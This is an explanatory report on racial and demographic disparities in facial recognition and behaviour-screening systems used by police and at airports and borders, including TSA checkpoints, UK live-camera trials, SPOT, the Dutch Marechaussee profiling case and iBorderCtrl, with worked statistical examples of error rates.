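As with Rite Aid's choice of stores, where police put cameras can expose one group to more errors than another. Suppose a live system wrongly flags one in 5,000 passers-by of any race, and 10,000 people pass its cameras each day. It will produce about 20 false alerts in ten days. If police spend five of those days in a district where half of the passers-by are Black and five in one where a tenth are, about six of the alerts will flag Black people. With eight days in the first district and two in the second, about eight will. Permanent cameras fix such a choice in place.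 The Metropolitan Police attached cameras to lampposts in Croydon, in south London, for a six-month pilot, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*.

The racial makeup of a watch list affects who is falsely matched, because most false matches are between people of the same ethnicity. If a list has 600 Black and 400 white faces, and the software is equally likely to confuse any two people of the same group, an innocent Black passer-by is 1.5 times as likely to be falsely matched as an innocent white one. Computer Weekly reports that senior officers from the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police told a parliamentary committee in 2023 that they chose images by crime category, without assessing the threat from each person. Choosing by a category such as drug possession will carry any past disparity in searches and arrests into the list.

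Officers using a phone app choose whose face to scan. Ethnic minorities were 24% of the people South Wales Police scanned this way in 2025, but about 7% of the local population and 11% of people arrested, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans* (2026). Members of ethnic minorities were about four times as likely as white people to be scanned relative to their share of the population, and about two and a half times as likely relative to their share of arrests. The force scanned only 271 people, but chance is a poor explanation for such a gap. If the scans had matched the arrest figures, about 30 of those people would have been from ethnic minorities, rather than about 65. The algorithm could not have caused this disparity, because officers chose the people before it compared any faces. The totals do not include the officers' reasons, so they cannot establish whether the officers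 were profiling.

US immigration agents have used a similar app, Mobile Fortify, which the news outlet 404 Media revealed in June 2025. An agent photographs someone, and the app compares the picture with government photographs to find a name and immigration record. Agents choose whom to scan, and in September 2025 the Supreme Court suspended an order that had barred agents in the Los Angeles area from stopping people solely because of factors such as apparent ethnicity, language and type of work. If agents mostly scan people who look Latino to them, most false matches will involve Latino people, whatever the algorithm's error rates.

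Immigration and Customs Enforcement also seems to have given matches far more weight than a lead deserves. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, told 404 Media that the agency treated a match as a "definitive" determination of status, which could outweigh a birth certificate. This is dangerous because any match for a citizen who is not in the database will be wrong. In January 2026, 404 Media reported an official's testimony that two scans of the same detained woman had produced two different names, both wrong.

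### The case for police use

Police argue that face recognition gives them leads they would otherwise lack, and that officers remain responsible for checking them. The UK government's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* describes a man who admitted 79 burglaries after a search identified him. In another case, several men forced their way into a vulnerable woman's home and one assaulted her. A search identified a suspect within 10 minutes, and police made an arrest within a day. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) says the technology helps catch thousands of dangerous criminals a year.

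These are real benefits, and giving up the software would not end wrongful arrests, since witnesses and officers misidentify people without it. Police can also raise the match threshold where false matches are too common. But successful cases chosen by the government do not show how many leads were wrong or how many offenders police would have found anyway. A fair comparison would follow every lead from face searches and other methods, and count the correct and wrongful arrests each produced.

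Shaun Thompson and the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch took the Metropolitan Police to court, arguing that the force's policy left officers too much freedom to decide where to use live facial recognition cameras. The High Court's ruling in April 2026 did not end the force's use of the cameras. Whether the cameras treat groups equally still has to be measured, whatever a court decides about the policy's lawfulness. In November the Home Office announced new legislation and an independent watchdog, a week before the inspectorate complained that no comprehensive law governed the technology.

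That month, a US judge addressed the weight of a match more directly, writing in Osorio's lawsuit that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the ruling only allows the case to continue. Osorio alleges in the complaint that the Florence police already had a policy of treating matches as leads.

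### Detroit's tighter rules

Detroit's June 2024 settlement with Robert Williams stopped police from relying on a lineup alone to confirm a facial recognition match. According to the ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy*, police may not arrest anyone solely because of a match or a lineup that directly follows one. They need independent and reliable evidence linking a suspect to the crime before they hold a lineup. Officers must receive training on the technology's errors, and a federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

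Detroit police made 100 searches in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025. The department attributes the fall to the new rules, although searches had already declined from 136 in 2021. The rules have greatly reduced the number of people exposed to a false match, but they have not changed whom police search for. All nine searches in 2025 were for Black males, and only one produced a lead.

It is harder to tell whether each remaining search is safer. The ACLU's list has no Detroit arrest after Woodruff's, but police made only 37 searches in 2024 and 2025 combined. Even if one search in 100 led to a wrongful arrest, there would be about a 69% chance that 37 searches led to none. The department has no figures on how many searches led to an arrest or conviction, so it is also unknown how many crimes go unsolved because police search less.

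The settlement also required an audit of every case since 2017 in which police used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. According to an ACLU summary (2024), police must tell the prosecutor if a match, alone or with a lineup, was the only evidence. The department told BridgeDetroit in 2026 that it had finished the audit, but could not immediately provide a summary of the findings, which could reveal previously uncounted wrongful arrests.

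## Face matching at airports

The danger in the police cases was a false match, but at an airport checkpoint a traveller usually wants a match, because it lets them through. Airports use face matching in three ways. A document check compares the traveller's face with the photograph in their passport or driving licence. A passenger-list check compares it with stored photographs of the people expected that day or on that flight. A watch-list search checks everyone who passes a camera against a list of wanted people.

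| Use | Who a false positive harms | Who a false negative harms |
|---|---|---|
| Document check | The owner of a document that someone else is using, and anyone the impostor endangers | A genuine traveller, who has to wait while an officer checks the document |
| Passenger-list check | A passenger whose identity the system gives to someone else | A genuine traveller, who has to show a document after all |
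| Watch-list search | An innocent traveller, whom officers may question and who may miss a flight | Possible victims of a wanted person who walks past unnoticed |

The same fault in an algorithm can therefore help a group in one place and harm it in another. The Police National Database algorithm seemed to give Asian volunteers higher scores generally. An algorithm like that would delay Asian travellers less at document checks but set off more false alerts for them at a watch-list camera. Good results at a checkpoint are little reassurance about a watch-list search, even one that uses the same software.

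In a passenger-list check, as in a police search, a false match becomes more likely as the number of stored faces grows. Suppose an algorithm makes one false match per million comparisons. An impostor with no booking would have about a 0.03% chance of matching someone on a flight of 300 people. If the list covered all 30,000 people due at the checkpoint that day, the chance would be about 3%. It could be higher if most of the passengers shared the impostor's ethnicity and sex.

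### How the US checkpoints work

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens air passengers in the United States, checks travellers' identities with machines called CAT-2. The machine scans the traveller's identity document, photographs the traveller and compares the two pictures. If it fails to match them, an officer handles the check. Nextgov's *TSA's facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* reports that the process took 23 seconds on average in government tests, and that officials say the machine deletes the photographs after a match. TSA had the machines in just over 80 airports in January 2025. *Comply to Fly?* (Buolamwini, Raman and Dean, 2025) reports more than 2,100 machines in over 250 airports by that May, with plans for more than 430.

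Passenger-list checks take place at some boarding gates and in Touchless ID, an option for members of TSA PreCheck, the agency's faster screening programme for travellers it has vetted. *Every airport with TSA PreCheck Touchless ID* (Cudahy, 2026), a travel website's guide published by November 2026, lists the airports that offer the option. TSA was also introducing automatic gates that use biometrics, according to *TSA, CBP expand biometric and digital ID programs for air travel* (Liang, 2026).

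Travellers may refuse a face scan at a checkpoint. Miller (2026) wrote in late November, in *You don't have to let TSA scan your face*, that refusing would almost certainly have no major repercussions.

### The January 2025 test results

The Department of Homeland Security, which includes TSA, published results for its face recognition systems in January 2025. It had tested TSA's equipment on more than 1,600 volunteers in 2023 and 2024. TSA's CAT-2 scanner took a usable photograph and matched it to the document, each more than 99% of the time overall. The matching rate was lowest for Black volunteers, at 98%. It was over 99% for white volunteers, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

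By these figures, Black volunteers failed to match at least about twice as often as white volunteers. A million checks of each group would produce about 20,000 failures for Black travellers and fewer than 10,000 for white travellers. Each failure probably causes only a short delay while an officer looks at the document, a far smaller harm than a wrongful arrest. However, a traveller whose document photograph is old or no longer resembles them may have the same trouble on every trip. Buolamwini and colleagues note that this can happen to transgender travellers.

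The department said that the results did not vary significantly by race, sex, age or skin tone, but the test was too small to rule out a difference of one percentage point. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 98% and 99%, at the usual 5% significance level,

people needed in each group ≈ 7.84 × (0.98 × 0.02 + 0.99 × 0.01) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 2,300.

This assumes each person takes the test once. The department had little more than 1,600 volunteers across all groups, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the measured gap was due to chance, but better evidence that no group had a very high failure rate.

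The department was more explicit about this limit when it described tests for Customs and Border Protection, the agency that checks people entering and leaving the country. Biometric Update's *DHS releases ‘comprehensive’ report on use of face biometric systems* quotes its statement that matching rates in some of these tests varied by up to 2 or 3 percentage points with skin tone, race and age. The lowest rate for any group was 97%. The tests could reliably detect only differences of five points or more, so the department did not know whether the smaller ones were real. By the same formula, detecting a drop from 99% to 94% takes only about 210 people per group.

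All these rates describe how often the system recognises a genuine traveller. They don't show how often it would accept someone carrying another person's passport, and NIST has found much larger differences between groups in false positives than in false negatives. Catching impostors is also one of the main reasons for having the machines. In November 2024 twelve US senators complained that TSA had given Congress no evidence that it needed face recognition to catch fraudulent documents. To measure how often the machines accept impostors, a tester would ask volunteers to present the documents of other people of the same sex, ethnicity and similar age, and count how many were accepted in each group. Random pairs would make the test too easy, since few impostors would choose the document of someone who looked nothing like them.

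### Failures before any comparison

The largest disparity in the January 2025 results was in face detection. Before Touchless ID compares a face with its list, a separate algorithm checks that the photograph contains a face. In the prototype, this algorithm worked 93% of the time on average, and between 88% and 97% depending on the group. MeriTalk reports that it did less well for people with darker skin. Once the system had a usable photograph, matching worked more than 99% of the time.

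An evaluation of Touchless ID has to include everyone who stands in front of the camera, because not every face reaches the matching step. If matching succeeds for 99% of the faces that do, about 87% of people in the worst-served group would get through on the first attempt, compared with about 96% in the best-served group. An evaluator who looked only at matching would have missed this gap and concluded that the system worked almost perfectly.

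TSA quickly added a way to take the photograph manually, which the department says adds only 2 or 3 seconds. This was a sensible temporary repair that removed most of the harm to travellers but did not correct the algorithm. The department said it would test replacements later in 2025. It would be useful to know how often officers have to use the manual option, and for which travellers, because the success rate can easily leave out faults that staff routinely work around.

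Data from real checkpoints are harder to collect. Officials told Nextgov that TSA does limited testing at airports and can set the machines to keep data for it, but the machines normally store nothing. Deleting photographs protects travellers' privacy but leaves no record of who failed to match. Keeping more of them also has risks. *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding Passenger Facial* (Cope and Ladun, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the department's inspector general published a summary of an audit that found a "significant weakness" in how TSA's system protects passenger data. The detailed findings are classified. TSA could avoid most of the conflict between privacy and testing by testing only volunteers who agree to have their results kept.

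### The oversight board's staff report

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, had been examining face recognition in aviation since 2019. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed its three Democratic members, leaving one active member, too few for a formal vote. The resulting report appeared in May 2025. According to Biometric Update's *Oversight report fuels urgency of congressional push for TSA biometrics reform*, the remaining member, Beth Williams, released it without a vote, as the work of past and present staff.

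The staff examined two aspects of accuracy, the consequences of misidentifying a traveller and the effects on different demographic groups, and made recommendations on both. Other recommendations covered whether the programme is effective enough to be worth having, how TSA informs the public, travellers' rights, data handling, and safeguards against expansion or misuse. It was unclear whether TSA's leaders accepted the findings.

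The staff also found 97 complaints to TSA between May 2023 and February 2024 that mentioned face recognition. This number is almost useless as an estimate of errors, because TSA's complaint system had no category for the technology and travellers whom an officer waves through after a failed match have little reason to complain. If face recognition wrongly rejected 1% of a million travellers, it would delay 10,000 people, but perhaps only a handful would complain.

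Further testing may depend on whether the department still requires it. A 2023 directive required the tests whose results were published in January 2025. Buolamwini and colleagues report that the directive on oversight of the programme disappeared from the department's website in February 2025. Its removal does not prove that the department cancelled the policy, but it makes it harder for outsiders to hold TSA to it.

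### What hundreds of scorecards can show

The Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group founded by Joy Buolamwini of *Gender Shades*, asked travellers about their experiences of face scans at airports. Hundreds responded, describing trips through 91 airports between March 2024 and early June 2025. Of these travellers, 99% said no officer had told them they could opt out, and nearly three-quarters said they had received no notice of the scans. Half did not report seeing a sign, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Dr Joy Buolamwini and AJL Release Report on TSA’s Facial Recognition Technology* (2025). Some who tried to opt out described hostile treatment.

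The group recruited respondents through its website, social media, emails and newsletters, as part of a campaign that also told people about their right to refuse. People who were already worried about the scans or had had a bad experience were probably more likely to respond. A result of 99% from 400 randomly chosen travellers would be accurate to within about one percentage point, but that margin does not apply to volunteers, however many respond.

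The effect of self-selection can be large. Suppose that 2% of all travellers meet with hostility, and that they are 20 times as likely as other travellers to fill in a scorecard. The share of scorecards that report hostility would then be

(0.02 × 20) ÷ (0.02 × 20 + 0.98) ≈ 29%.

The scorecards are therefore good evidence that hostile treatment happens, but poor evidence of how often.

Self-selection is a much weaker explanation for the 99% figure. If officers had told half of travellers about the opt-out, those who were not told would have to be 99 times as likely to respond as those who were. Even if officers had told only one traveller in ten, the rest would have to be 11 times as likely to respond. Some respondents may have forgotten a brief remark, but spoken notice was very probably rare. Travellers may still have learned about the opt-out from signs, which TSA relies on to inform them.

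The scorecards cannot show whether the machines reject Black travellers more often, because people the machine rejects are more likely to fill in a form, and the group's newsletters may reach some communities more than others. The accounts are more useful for deciding what to test next. In a paired audit of the staff, an evaluator could send trained volunteers of different ethnicities to the same checkpoints, have them opt out in the same words, and compare how officers treat them.

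The Algorithmic Justice League wants TSA to stop using face recognition so that the public can debate it. The scorecards support its complaint that many travellers do not feel that the scans are voluntary, which would be a problem even if the machines worked equally well for everyone.

### A watch list at an invented airport

In a hypothetical airport, a camera compares 100,000 innocent travellers with a police watch list. Of these travellers, 80,000 belong to an ethnic group with a false-alert rate of 0.01%, and 20,000 belong to one with a rate of 0.1%.

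| | Larger group | Smaller group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent travellers | 80,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| False-alert rate | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.028% |
| False alerts | 8 | 20 | 28 |

The smaller group makes up 20% of the travellers but receives 20 of the 28 false alerts, or 71%. A supplier could truthfully advertise an overall false-alert rate of 0.028%, about one traveller in 3,600, without disclosing the tenfold difference between the groups' rates.

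Now suppose that another ten people, who are on the list, pass the camera, eight from the larger group and two from the smaller, and that the system recognises them all. Half of the 16 alerts for the larger group would be right, but only two of the 22 for the smaller group, or 9%. An officer who trusted every alert equally would trust those for the smaller group far too much. Over time, the officer might also notice that most of the people stopped come from that group and conclude that it contains more suspects, when in this example the same share of each group is wanted.

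### Police cameras at Manchester Airport and Holyhead

British police and immigration officers have started to run such searches on real travellers. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) lists a deployment at Manchester Airport on 14 January 2026, from 8.34am to 2.50pm. It led to the arrest of a man on suspicion of possessing drugs with intent to supply. The force later released him while enquiries continued.

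In the seven deployments listed just before the airport one, the cameras scanned about 134,000 faces and produced 61 alerts. The force recorded none of these as false, though it classed three as true but unconfirmed. This is a good result overall, but the register doesn't record ethnicity, so it cannot show whether the system was equally likely to recognise wanted people from different groups. The Cambridge researchers found a disparity of this kind in Essex.

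The Home Office has tried the technology at Holyhead, a Welsh port with ferries to Dublin, to find people returning in breach of a deportation order and people wanted for immigration offences. South Wales and Greater Manchester police managed the trial in November 2025. In the first three days, which covered ten sailings, one camera scanned 2,038 faces and produced no alerts from a watch list of 1,942 people, according to the Home Office's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026). By the end of the month, the trial had covered about 7,500 faces and led to one arrest or similar outcome, with no false alerts, according to Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition for immigration*. The target was a false-alert rate of 0.1%, which the invented airport would meet easily.

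A second trial began in the week of 23 February 2026. The Irish Times' *Facial recognition trial on Dublin-Holyhead route scans thousands but finds no matches* (2026) reports that the trials together covered more than 10,000 faces and produced two alerts, neither in the latest trial, while the watch list grew to 6,535 people. Officers arrested two people during the second trial even though nobody had matched the list, according to The Detail's *Dublin-Holyhead facial recognition trial scans thousands but finds no matches*. The Home Office did not explain how the arrests were connected with the cameras. If no alert led to the arrests, it is unclear how officers chose whom to stop.

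The Home Office's published results from Holyhead have no breakdown by ethnicity either. They record no false alerts, but this does not establish whether groups would be treated equally. If a fifth of 10,000 passengers belonged to a group with a false-alert rate of 0.1%, the chance of no false alerts among those 2,000 people would be about 14%. The list also adds to the risk for some travellers, because people with deportation orders are foreign nationals and innocent passengers of the same ethnic backgrounds are the most likely to resemble somebody on it.

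Opponents of the trials have used figures from elsewhere. In The Detail's *Irish officials warned before mass facial recognition scans on Dublin–Holyhead route*, Llinos Medi, the member of parliament for the area, pointed out that 80% of the people wrongly identified by live police cameras in London in 2025 were Black. This is a reason to check the results at ports, but the error rate for Black people can't be calculated without knowing how many people were wrongly identified and how many of the passers-by were Black.

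In its equality assessment, the Home Office says that it "will look to retain" anonymous demographic data when a false alert occurs, to investigate possible bias. To compare false alert rates, immigration officers would also need to estimate how many people of each ethnicity passed the camera, which they could do by asking a random sample of passengers. At the invented airport, the retained records would show 20 false alerts for one group and eight for the other, but the two groups' rates would have been equal if the first group had made up 71% of the travellers.

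In October 2026 Immigration Enforcement, the Home Office division behind the trials, set rules for using live face recognition. McConvey (2026) reports in *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement* that the rules cover safeguards for watch lists, cooperation with the police and accuracy thresholds. An accuracy threshold protects smaller groups only if the system must meet it for each group separately.

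## Behaviour screening and risk profiles at airports

Airport and border authorities have also tried to pick out travellers who are lying or planning harm from the way they behave, look or travel. These judgements are harder to check than a face match, where two photographs either show the same person or don't. An evaluator should first ask whether the signs the system looks for indicate a threat at all. If they don't, a system with equal error rates would still inconvenience travellers in every group with no security benefit. If the signs do indicate a threat, it is worth measuring whether they select some groups more than others.

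### SPOT, a points system for nervous passengers

The US programme Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT) relied on human officers. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) developed it in 2003 and introduced it across the country from 2007. *Aviation Security* (2013), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, describes how it worked. Pairs of officers watched the security queue for signs of stress, fear or deception, usually spending less than 30 seconds on each passenger. Each sign was worth points. Passengers who reached a threshold had a pat-down, a bag search and a casual conversation, and this extra screening took 13 minutes on average. If a passenger reached another threshold, or officers found something such as a forged document, the officers called the police.

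By 2012 TSA had about 3,000 behaviour detection officers at 176 airports, and the programme had cost about $900 million since 2007. Its points and thresholds work like those of a software risk score, except that people chose which signs earn points instead of training a program to find them.

The scientific support for the signs was weak. GAO reviewed four analyses that combined more than 400 studies from 60 years of research. On average, people judging by behaviour correctly identified whether someone was lying 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If that rate applies equally to lies and truths, a judgement that someone is lying raises the odds that they are by a factor of only about 1.17 (0.54 ÷ 0.46). One of the analyses found that people trained in fields such as law enforcement did no better than others. Another found that people tend to move their hands, feet and legs less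 when they lie, although most people expect the opposite.

A 2011 study of SPOT commissioned by the Department of Homeland Security reported that 14 of 41 signs were linked with carrying forged documents or illegal items, or with being arrested. GAO repeated the analysis with more of the data and found 18 such signs, but also 20 that were more common among passengers with none of these outcomes. The records were too unreliable to settle whether the signs were linked with these outcomes. They also covered only passengers whom officers had already selected, so they could not show how common each sign was among ordinary travellers.

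Another part of the study compared 23,265 passengers selected by SPOT with 71,589 selected at random, and found more high-risk passengers in the SPOT group. However, the officers knew how each passenger had been chosen and may have searched the random group less carefully. The department could have avoided this problem by assigning the searches to staff who did not know the reason for each selection.

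As with the risk scores in the courts, the outcome recorded for SPOT was a substitute for the one that mattered. TSA wanted to find people planning attacks, but the study counted forged documents, illegal items and arrests. A sign that helps find drug smugglers may be useless for finding terrorists. At 49 airports in 2011 and 2012, officers selected about 61,000 passengers and referred 8,700 of them to the police, who arrested 365, or 0.6% of those selected. TSA officials said they rarely, if ever, learned whether investigations of SPOT passengers had found a link to terrorism.

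### Who looked suspicious

The Intercept, a US news site, obtained records covering five weeks in 2007 at one large airport. Officers selected 429 passengers and referred 47 to the police, who arrested 16. Fourteen of the arrests were for being in the country illegally, and none was for terrorism. Some of these passengers told officers they were nervous because of their immigration status. A former officer said the signs pointed to people who were confused because they had never been in an airport. Nervousness can therefore act as a proxy for immigration status, and so for ethnicity, even if officers ignore skin colour.

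Officers may also use appearance directly and describe it as behaviour. GAO cites a small 2010 study of a similar programme in another country, where security officials were more likely to question passengers selected for their behaviour than passengers selected at random. The two groups also looked different, and the difference in questioning disappeared when the researchers compared the first group with passengers of similar appearance. They concluded that the original result owed more to profiling than to observing behaviour.

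TSA required officers to ignore race, ethnicity and religion, but investigators concluded in 2010 that a manager at Newark airport had directed some profiling, and TSA dismissed the manager. An investigation in Honolulu found no evidence of profiling. In Boston, officers accused colleagues of selecting passengers by race to increase referrals to the police. The department's inspector general found no sign of racial profiling to meet quotas, but found evidence of "appearance profiling". GAO interviewed 25 randomly chosen officers at four airports, and five said they had seen profiling at their own airport. Nobody could check these accounts against the records, because the SPOT database had no field for race.

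The department rejected GAO's advice to limit funding. It argued that most of the research did not reflect conditions at an airport, that unpublished studies supported the method, and that SPOT looked for fear and stress and did not try to identify liars. The first objection has some merit, since a student lying in a laboratory risks much less than an attacker. But GAO had also considered a classified review supplied by the department and research on high-stakes lies, including a police interview with an accused murderer. Even if the research does not apply to airports, the department still needs evidence from airports that fear and stress indicate an attacker.

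TSA later shortened its list to 36 signs, including how a person swallows and how wide their eyes are open. It cited 178 sources to support them. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found that 137 of these were news articles, opinion pieces, presentations, screenshots of medical websites and similar material. Only three of the 178 provided valid evidence for the signs TSA cited them for, and 28 of the 36 signs had no valid support. The programme still had about 2,400 officers at that time and cost $186 million, according to BuzzFeed.

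TSA ended the separate programme and abolished the post of behaviour detection officer in early fiscal year 2018. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) reports that screeners trained in behaviour detection still used it, mostly alongside dog teams. TSA did not add a check for profiling to supervisors' checklists until October 2019.

TSA received about 3,700 civil rights complaints about passenger screening between October 2015 and February 2018. Its staff reviewed 2,059 complaints and found signs of possible discrimination and unprofessional conduct in 1,066. These figures cover all screening and do not separate out complaints about behaviour detection. Complaint counts also cannot replace a record of whom officers refer for extra screening. GAO has separately found that TSA had not collected data on these referrals to determine whether its practices select some passengers, such as transgender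 people or those who wear religious headwear, more often than others.

### Mpanzu Bamenga at Eindhoven

The Royal Netherlands Marechaussee, the Dutch border police, openly included ethnicity among the signs it used to select travellers for checks. In April 2018, its officers took Mpanzu Bamenga, a Black Dutch politician born in Congo, out of the line for a check when he flew home to Eindhoven from a conference in Rome. According to Jelle Klaas, a lawyer who represented him, Bamenga matched the force's profile of a "Nigerian money smuggler", which consisted of walking fast, wearing a suit and not looking Dutch.

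People wrote and applied this profile, and no algorithm selected Bamenga. The Court of Appeal of The Hague's *Amnesty Netherlands c.s. v The State of the Netherlands* (2023) describes the method. The force's intelligence division drew up profiles of particular migration patterns, and officers heard about the relevant one before a check. They then used a technique called "predictive profiling" to look for people with several of its signs. If the force had information linking ethnicity to the migration pattern, it allowed ethnicity to be one of the signs, but never the only one.

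Bamenga sued the State together with Amnesty International, two other organisations and an airline pilot whom officers had stopped on three of his four or five flights into Rotterdam within a few months in 2015. In September 2021 the district court ruled against them. The judge said a role for ethnicity "is not by definition discriminatory" (DutchNews.nl, 2021). The court accepted that appearance could sometimes be an objective indication of nationality or origin. It also accepted the State's claim that random checks would be much less effective. Officers could not check every passenger on a flight from another country in Europe's Schengen area, because that would be a prohibited border control.

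That November, the force said it would stop using ethnicity, according to DutchNews.nl (2021). But on appeal, the State's own description showed that the practice had changed little, if at all.

In February 2023 the Court of Appeal reversed the judgment. It applied the "but for" test, asking whether officers would have stopped the same person if only their appearance had been different. The State had argued that officers used ethnicity only when necessary. The court reasoned that ethnicity could be necessary only if it changed who was stopped, so by the State's own argument it was decisive, even when the profile included other signs. One of the State's examples was a profile of Nigerian women travelling from Rome to Rotterdam. A white woman on the same flight who met every other condition would not have matched it.

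The State also failed to show that the method worked. It gave no figures for how often appearance correctly indicated nationality, which is a legal status that officers cannot normally see. It mentioned a trial in which it said the checks had become useless without intelligence, but did not give the court the results. Even if that claim is true, it supports using intelligence about routes and smuggling methods, and does not show that using skin colour makes the checks more effective. The force could have tested this by having officers use the same profile with and without the ethnic element, and comparing the number of offences found per 100 stops.

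The court banned the State from selecting people for these checks wholly or partly because of race. The State did not appeal, so the ruling is final. *Royal Marechaussee ruling final*, a statement by PILP-NJCM, one of the groups behind the case, reports that a minister told parliament the ruling also applied to other government bodies making similar selections. In December 2025, however, the Dutch Council of State, which advises on new laws, rejected a proposal to ban ethnic profiling explicitly in law, according to NL Times' *Koningklijke Marechaussee*.

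### How a model would learn the profile

The border police said their profiles rested on "historical experiences and figures", among other information.

 

Liberties, a European civil rights network, quotes that explanation from a local newspaper. An engineer would also use figures of this kind to train a model. In the invented example below, 11,000 passengers walk fast and wear suits, and 2% of each ethnic group carry undeclared cash. Officers stop 1% of the white passengers and 40% of the Black passengers, choosing at random within each group.

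| | White passengers | Black passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Walking fast in a suit | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Carrying undeclared cash | 200 | 20 |
| Stopped | 100 | 400 |
| Found with cash | 2 | 8 |
| Share of all passengers found with cash | 0.02% | 0.8% |
| Share of stopped passengers found with cash | 2% | 2% |

The model's scores depend on the label it is trained to predict. If the label is "stopped", the model learns to imitate the officers and gives white passengers a score of about 1 out of 100 and Black passengers about 40. A threshold of 20 would then flag every Black passenger and no white passengers, a greater disparity than in the officers' own stops. If the label is "found with cash" and everyone else is counted as innocent, Black passengers appear 40 times as risky, and new stops would reinforce the error, as police patrols can.

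If the engineer trains the model only on people who were stopped, the difference disappears, because officers found cash on 2% of the people they stopped in each group. This works only because the officers in the example chose at random within each group. Real officers might stop white passengers only on strong suspicion, which would make white passengers look riskier in the records. Removing ethnicity from the data would not be enough either, since a name or place of birth can stand in for it.

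### iBorderCtrl, a lie detector for travellers

From 2016 to 2019 the European Union funded iBorderCtrl, a project that tried to automate lie detection at the border. It received €4.5 million and held trials in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. Travellers answered questions from an animated border guard on their own computer while the webcam filmed their faces. At the border, a human guard then saw a score for how truthful the system had judged them to be.

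*The politics of deceptive borders* (Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, 2019) describes how developers trained iBorderCtrl's deception detector. They filmed 32 people acting as truthful or deceptive travellers. The deceptive ones received a false identity and packed a suitcase with a forbidden item, such as soap powder representing drugs. Software divided the answers into one-second clips and described each clip with 38 features, such as blinks, head movements and reddening of the face. A neural network learned which combinations went with the label "deceptive".

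The 86,586 examples came from only 32 faces, or about 2,700 per person. Twenty-two participants were White European and ten were Asian or Arabic; 22 were men and ten were women. Sex was one of the 38 features, so if seven of the ten women had happened to play liars, the network could have learned to treat being a woman as a sign of lying. The project's public documents do not explain how the developers assigned the roles.

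The developers reported that the system correctly identified deception 73.66% of the time and truthfulness 75.55% of the time. They tested it on nine pairs of people left out of the training, and the results varied widely between pairs. If each person counted as either right or wrong, a rate of about 75% from nine people would have a standard error of about 14 percentage points, so the true rate could be close to chance.

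Even if the reported rates are right, most of the system's flags would be wrong. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 travellers lie.

| | Flagged as lying | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | 37 | 13 | 50 |
| Truthful | 232 | 718 | 950 |
| Total | 269 | 731 | 1,000 |

Only 37 of the 269 flags, or about 14%, are right. If 1% of travellers lied, the figure would be about 3%.

In The Intercept's *We Tested Europe's New Lie Detector for Travelers*, a reporter tried the system at the border between Serbia and Hungary. She answered all 16 questions honestly, and the system judged four answers false. That is close to the average of 3.9 errors expected for 16 truthful answers at the developers' own error rate of 24.45%. The system suggested further checks, but the guard did not carry them out. She learned her result only by making a formal request under privacy law.

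Giovanni Buttarelli, then head of the EU's data protection authority, worried that the system might discriminate by ethnic origin. The published test was too small to settle this. Even if it had covered all 32 participants, the difference in accuracy between the 22 White European participants and the ten others would have had a standard error of about 17 percentage points, so only a very large gap would have been detectable. The project claimed on its website that discrimination could not occur because the test was voluntary. But volunteers can still receive unequal results, and people who refuse may attract suspicion if the test becomes routine.

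A larger and more balanced group would have made the error rates easier to measure, but the labels would still have been a problem because the network learned to distinguish people the developers had told to lie from those they had told to be honest. Someone told to lie about soap powder has little to fear, while an honest asylum seeker may be terrified of being sent back. Minkin and Brandner (2024), in *Borderline decisions?*, also question whether the project had enough justification for using the system.

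Other lie detectors have had similar problems. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik report that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions tested a voice-based detector for three years and spent £2.4 million before concluding that it was not useful.

### Racial bias in emotion recognition

Some programs try to identify emotions, such as anger or fear, rather than detect lies. Lauren Rhue's 2018 paper *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* tested two of them on official photographs of professional basketball players in the United States. The Chinese program Face++ rated Black players as angrier than white players, and Microsoft's program rated them as more contemptuous. The difference in anger remained when Rhue compared players who smiled to a similar degree. The difference in contempt appeared when players' expressions were ambiguous and disappeared as their smiles widened.

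Nobody can tell from the photographs what the players felt, so the study could not measure how often each program was wrong. But it compared similar smiles, so the players' expressions probably do not explain the whole difference in Face++'s anger ratings. An airport that used such a program to look for hostility would probably send more Black travellers for questioning. The result may not apply to current products, and Microsoft has since withdrawn its emotion feature from general use. A buyer in 2026 would need to repeat the test on the version offered for sale.

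Training data could cause this kind of bias, because the labels often come from people who look at photographs and name the emotion. In 2002 Hillary Elfenbein and Nalini Ambady combined many earlier studies and found that people recognise emotions more accurately in members of their own national, ethnic or regional group. If most of the people labelling the photographs are white, they may misread non-white faces more often, and the program will learn their mistakes. A more varied group of labellers might reduce this bias.

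A program could recognise every scowl equally well in all groups and still be poor at detecting anger. In a 2019 review, Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues found that people often do not scowl when they are angry, and that they also scowl for other reasons, such as concentrating. Inferring from anger that someone intends to commit a crime requires another unproven step.

### Cameras that look for unusual behaviour

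Airports are also adding AI to ordinary security cameras. *How AI is used in the Atlanta airport's vast surveillance camera network* (Yamanouchi, 2026) reports that Hartsfield-Jackson airport uses it with thousands of cameras in and just outside its terminals. The airport says this helps staff respond faster to possible security problems and other emergencies. In Dubai, the airport company's chief executive has suggested alerts for passengers who seem lost or are walking the wrong way. *Dubai Airports CEO Envisions AI Tracking to Assist Passengers* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company has not announced plans to introduce them.

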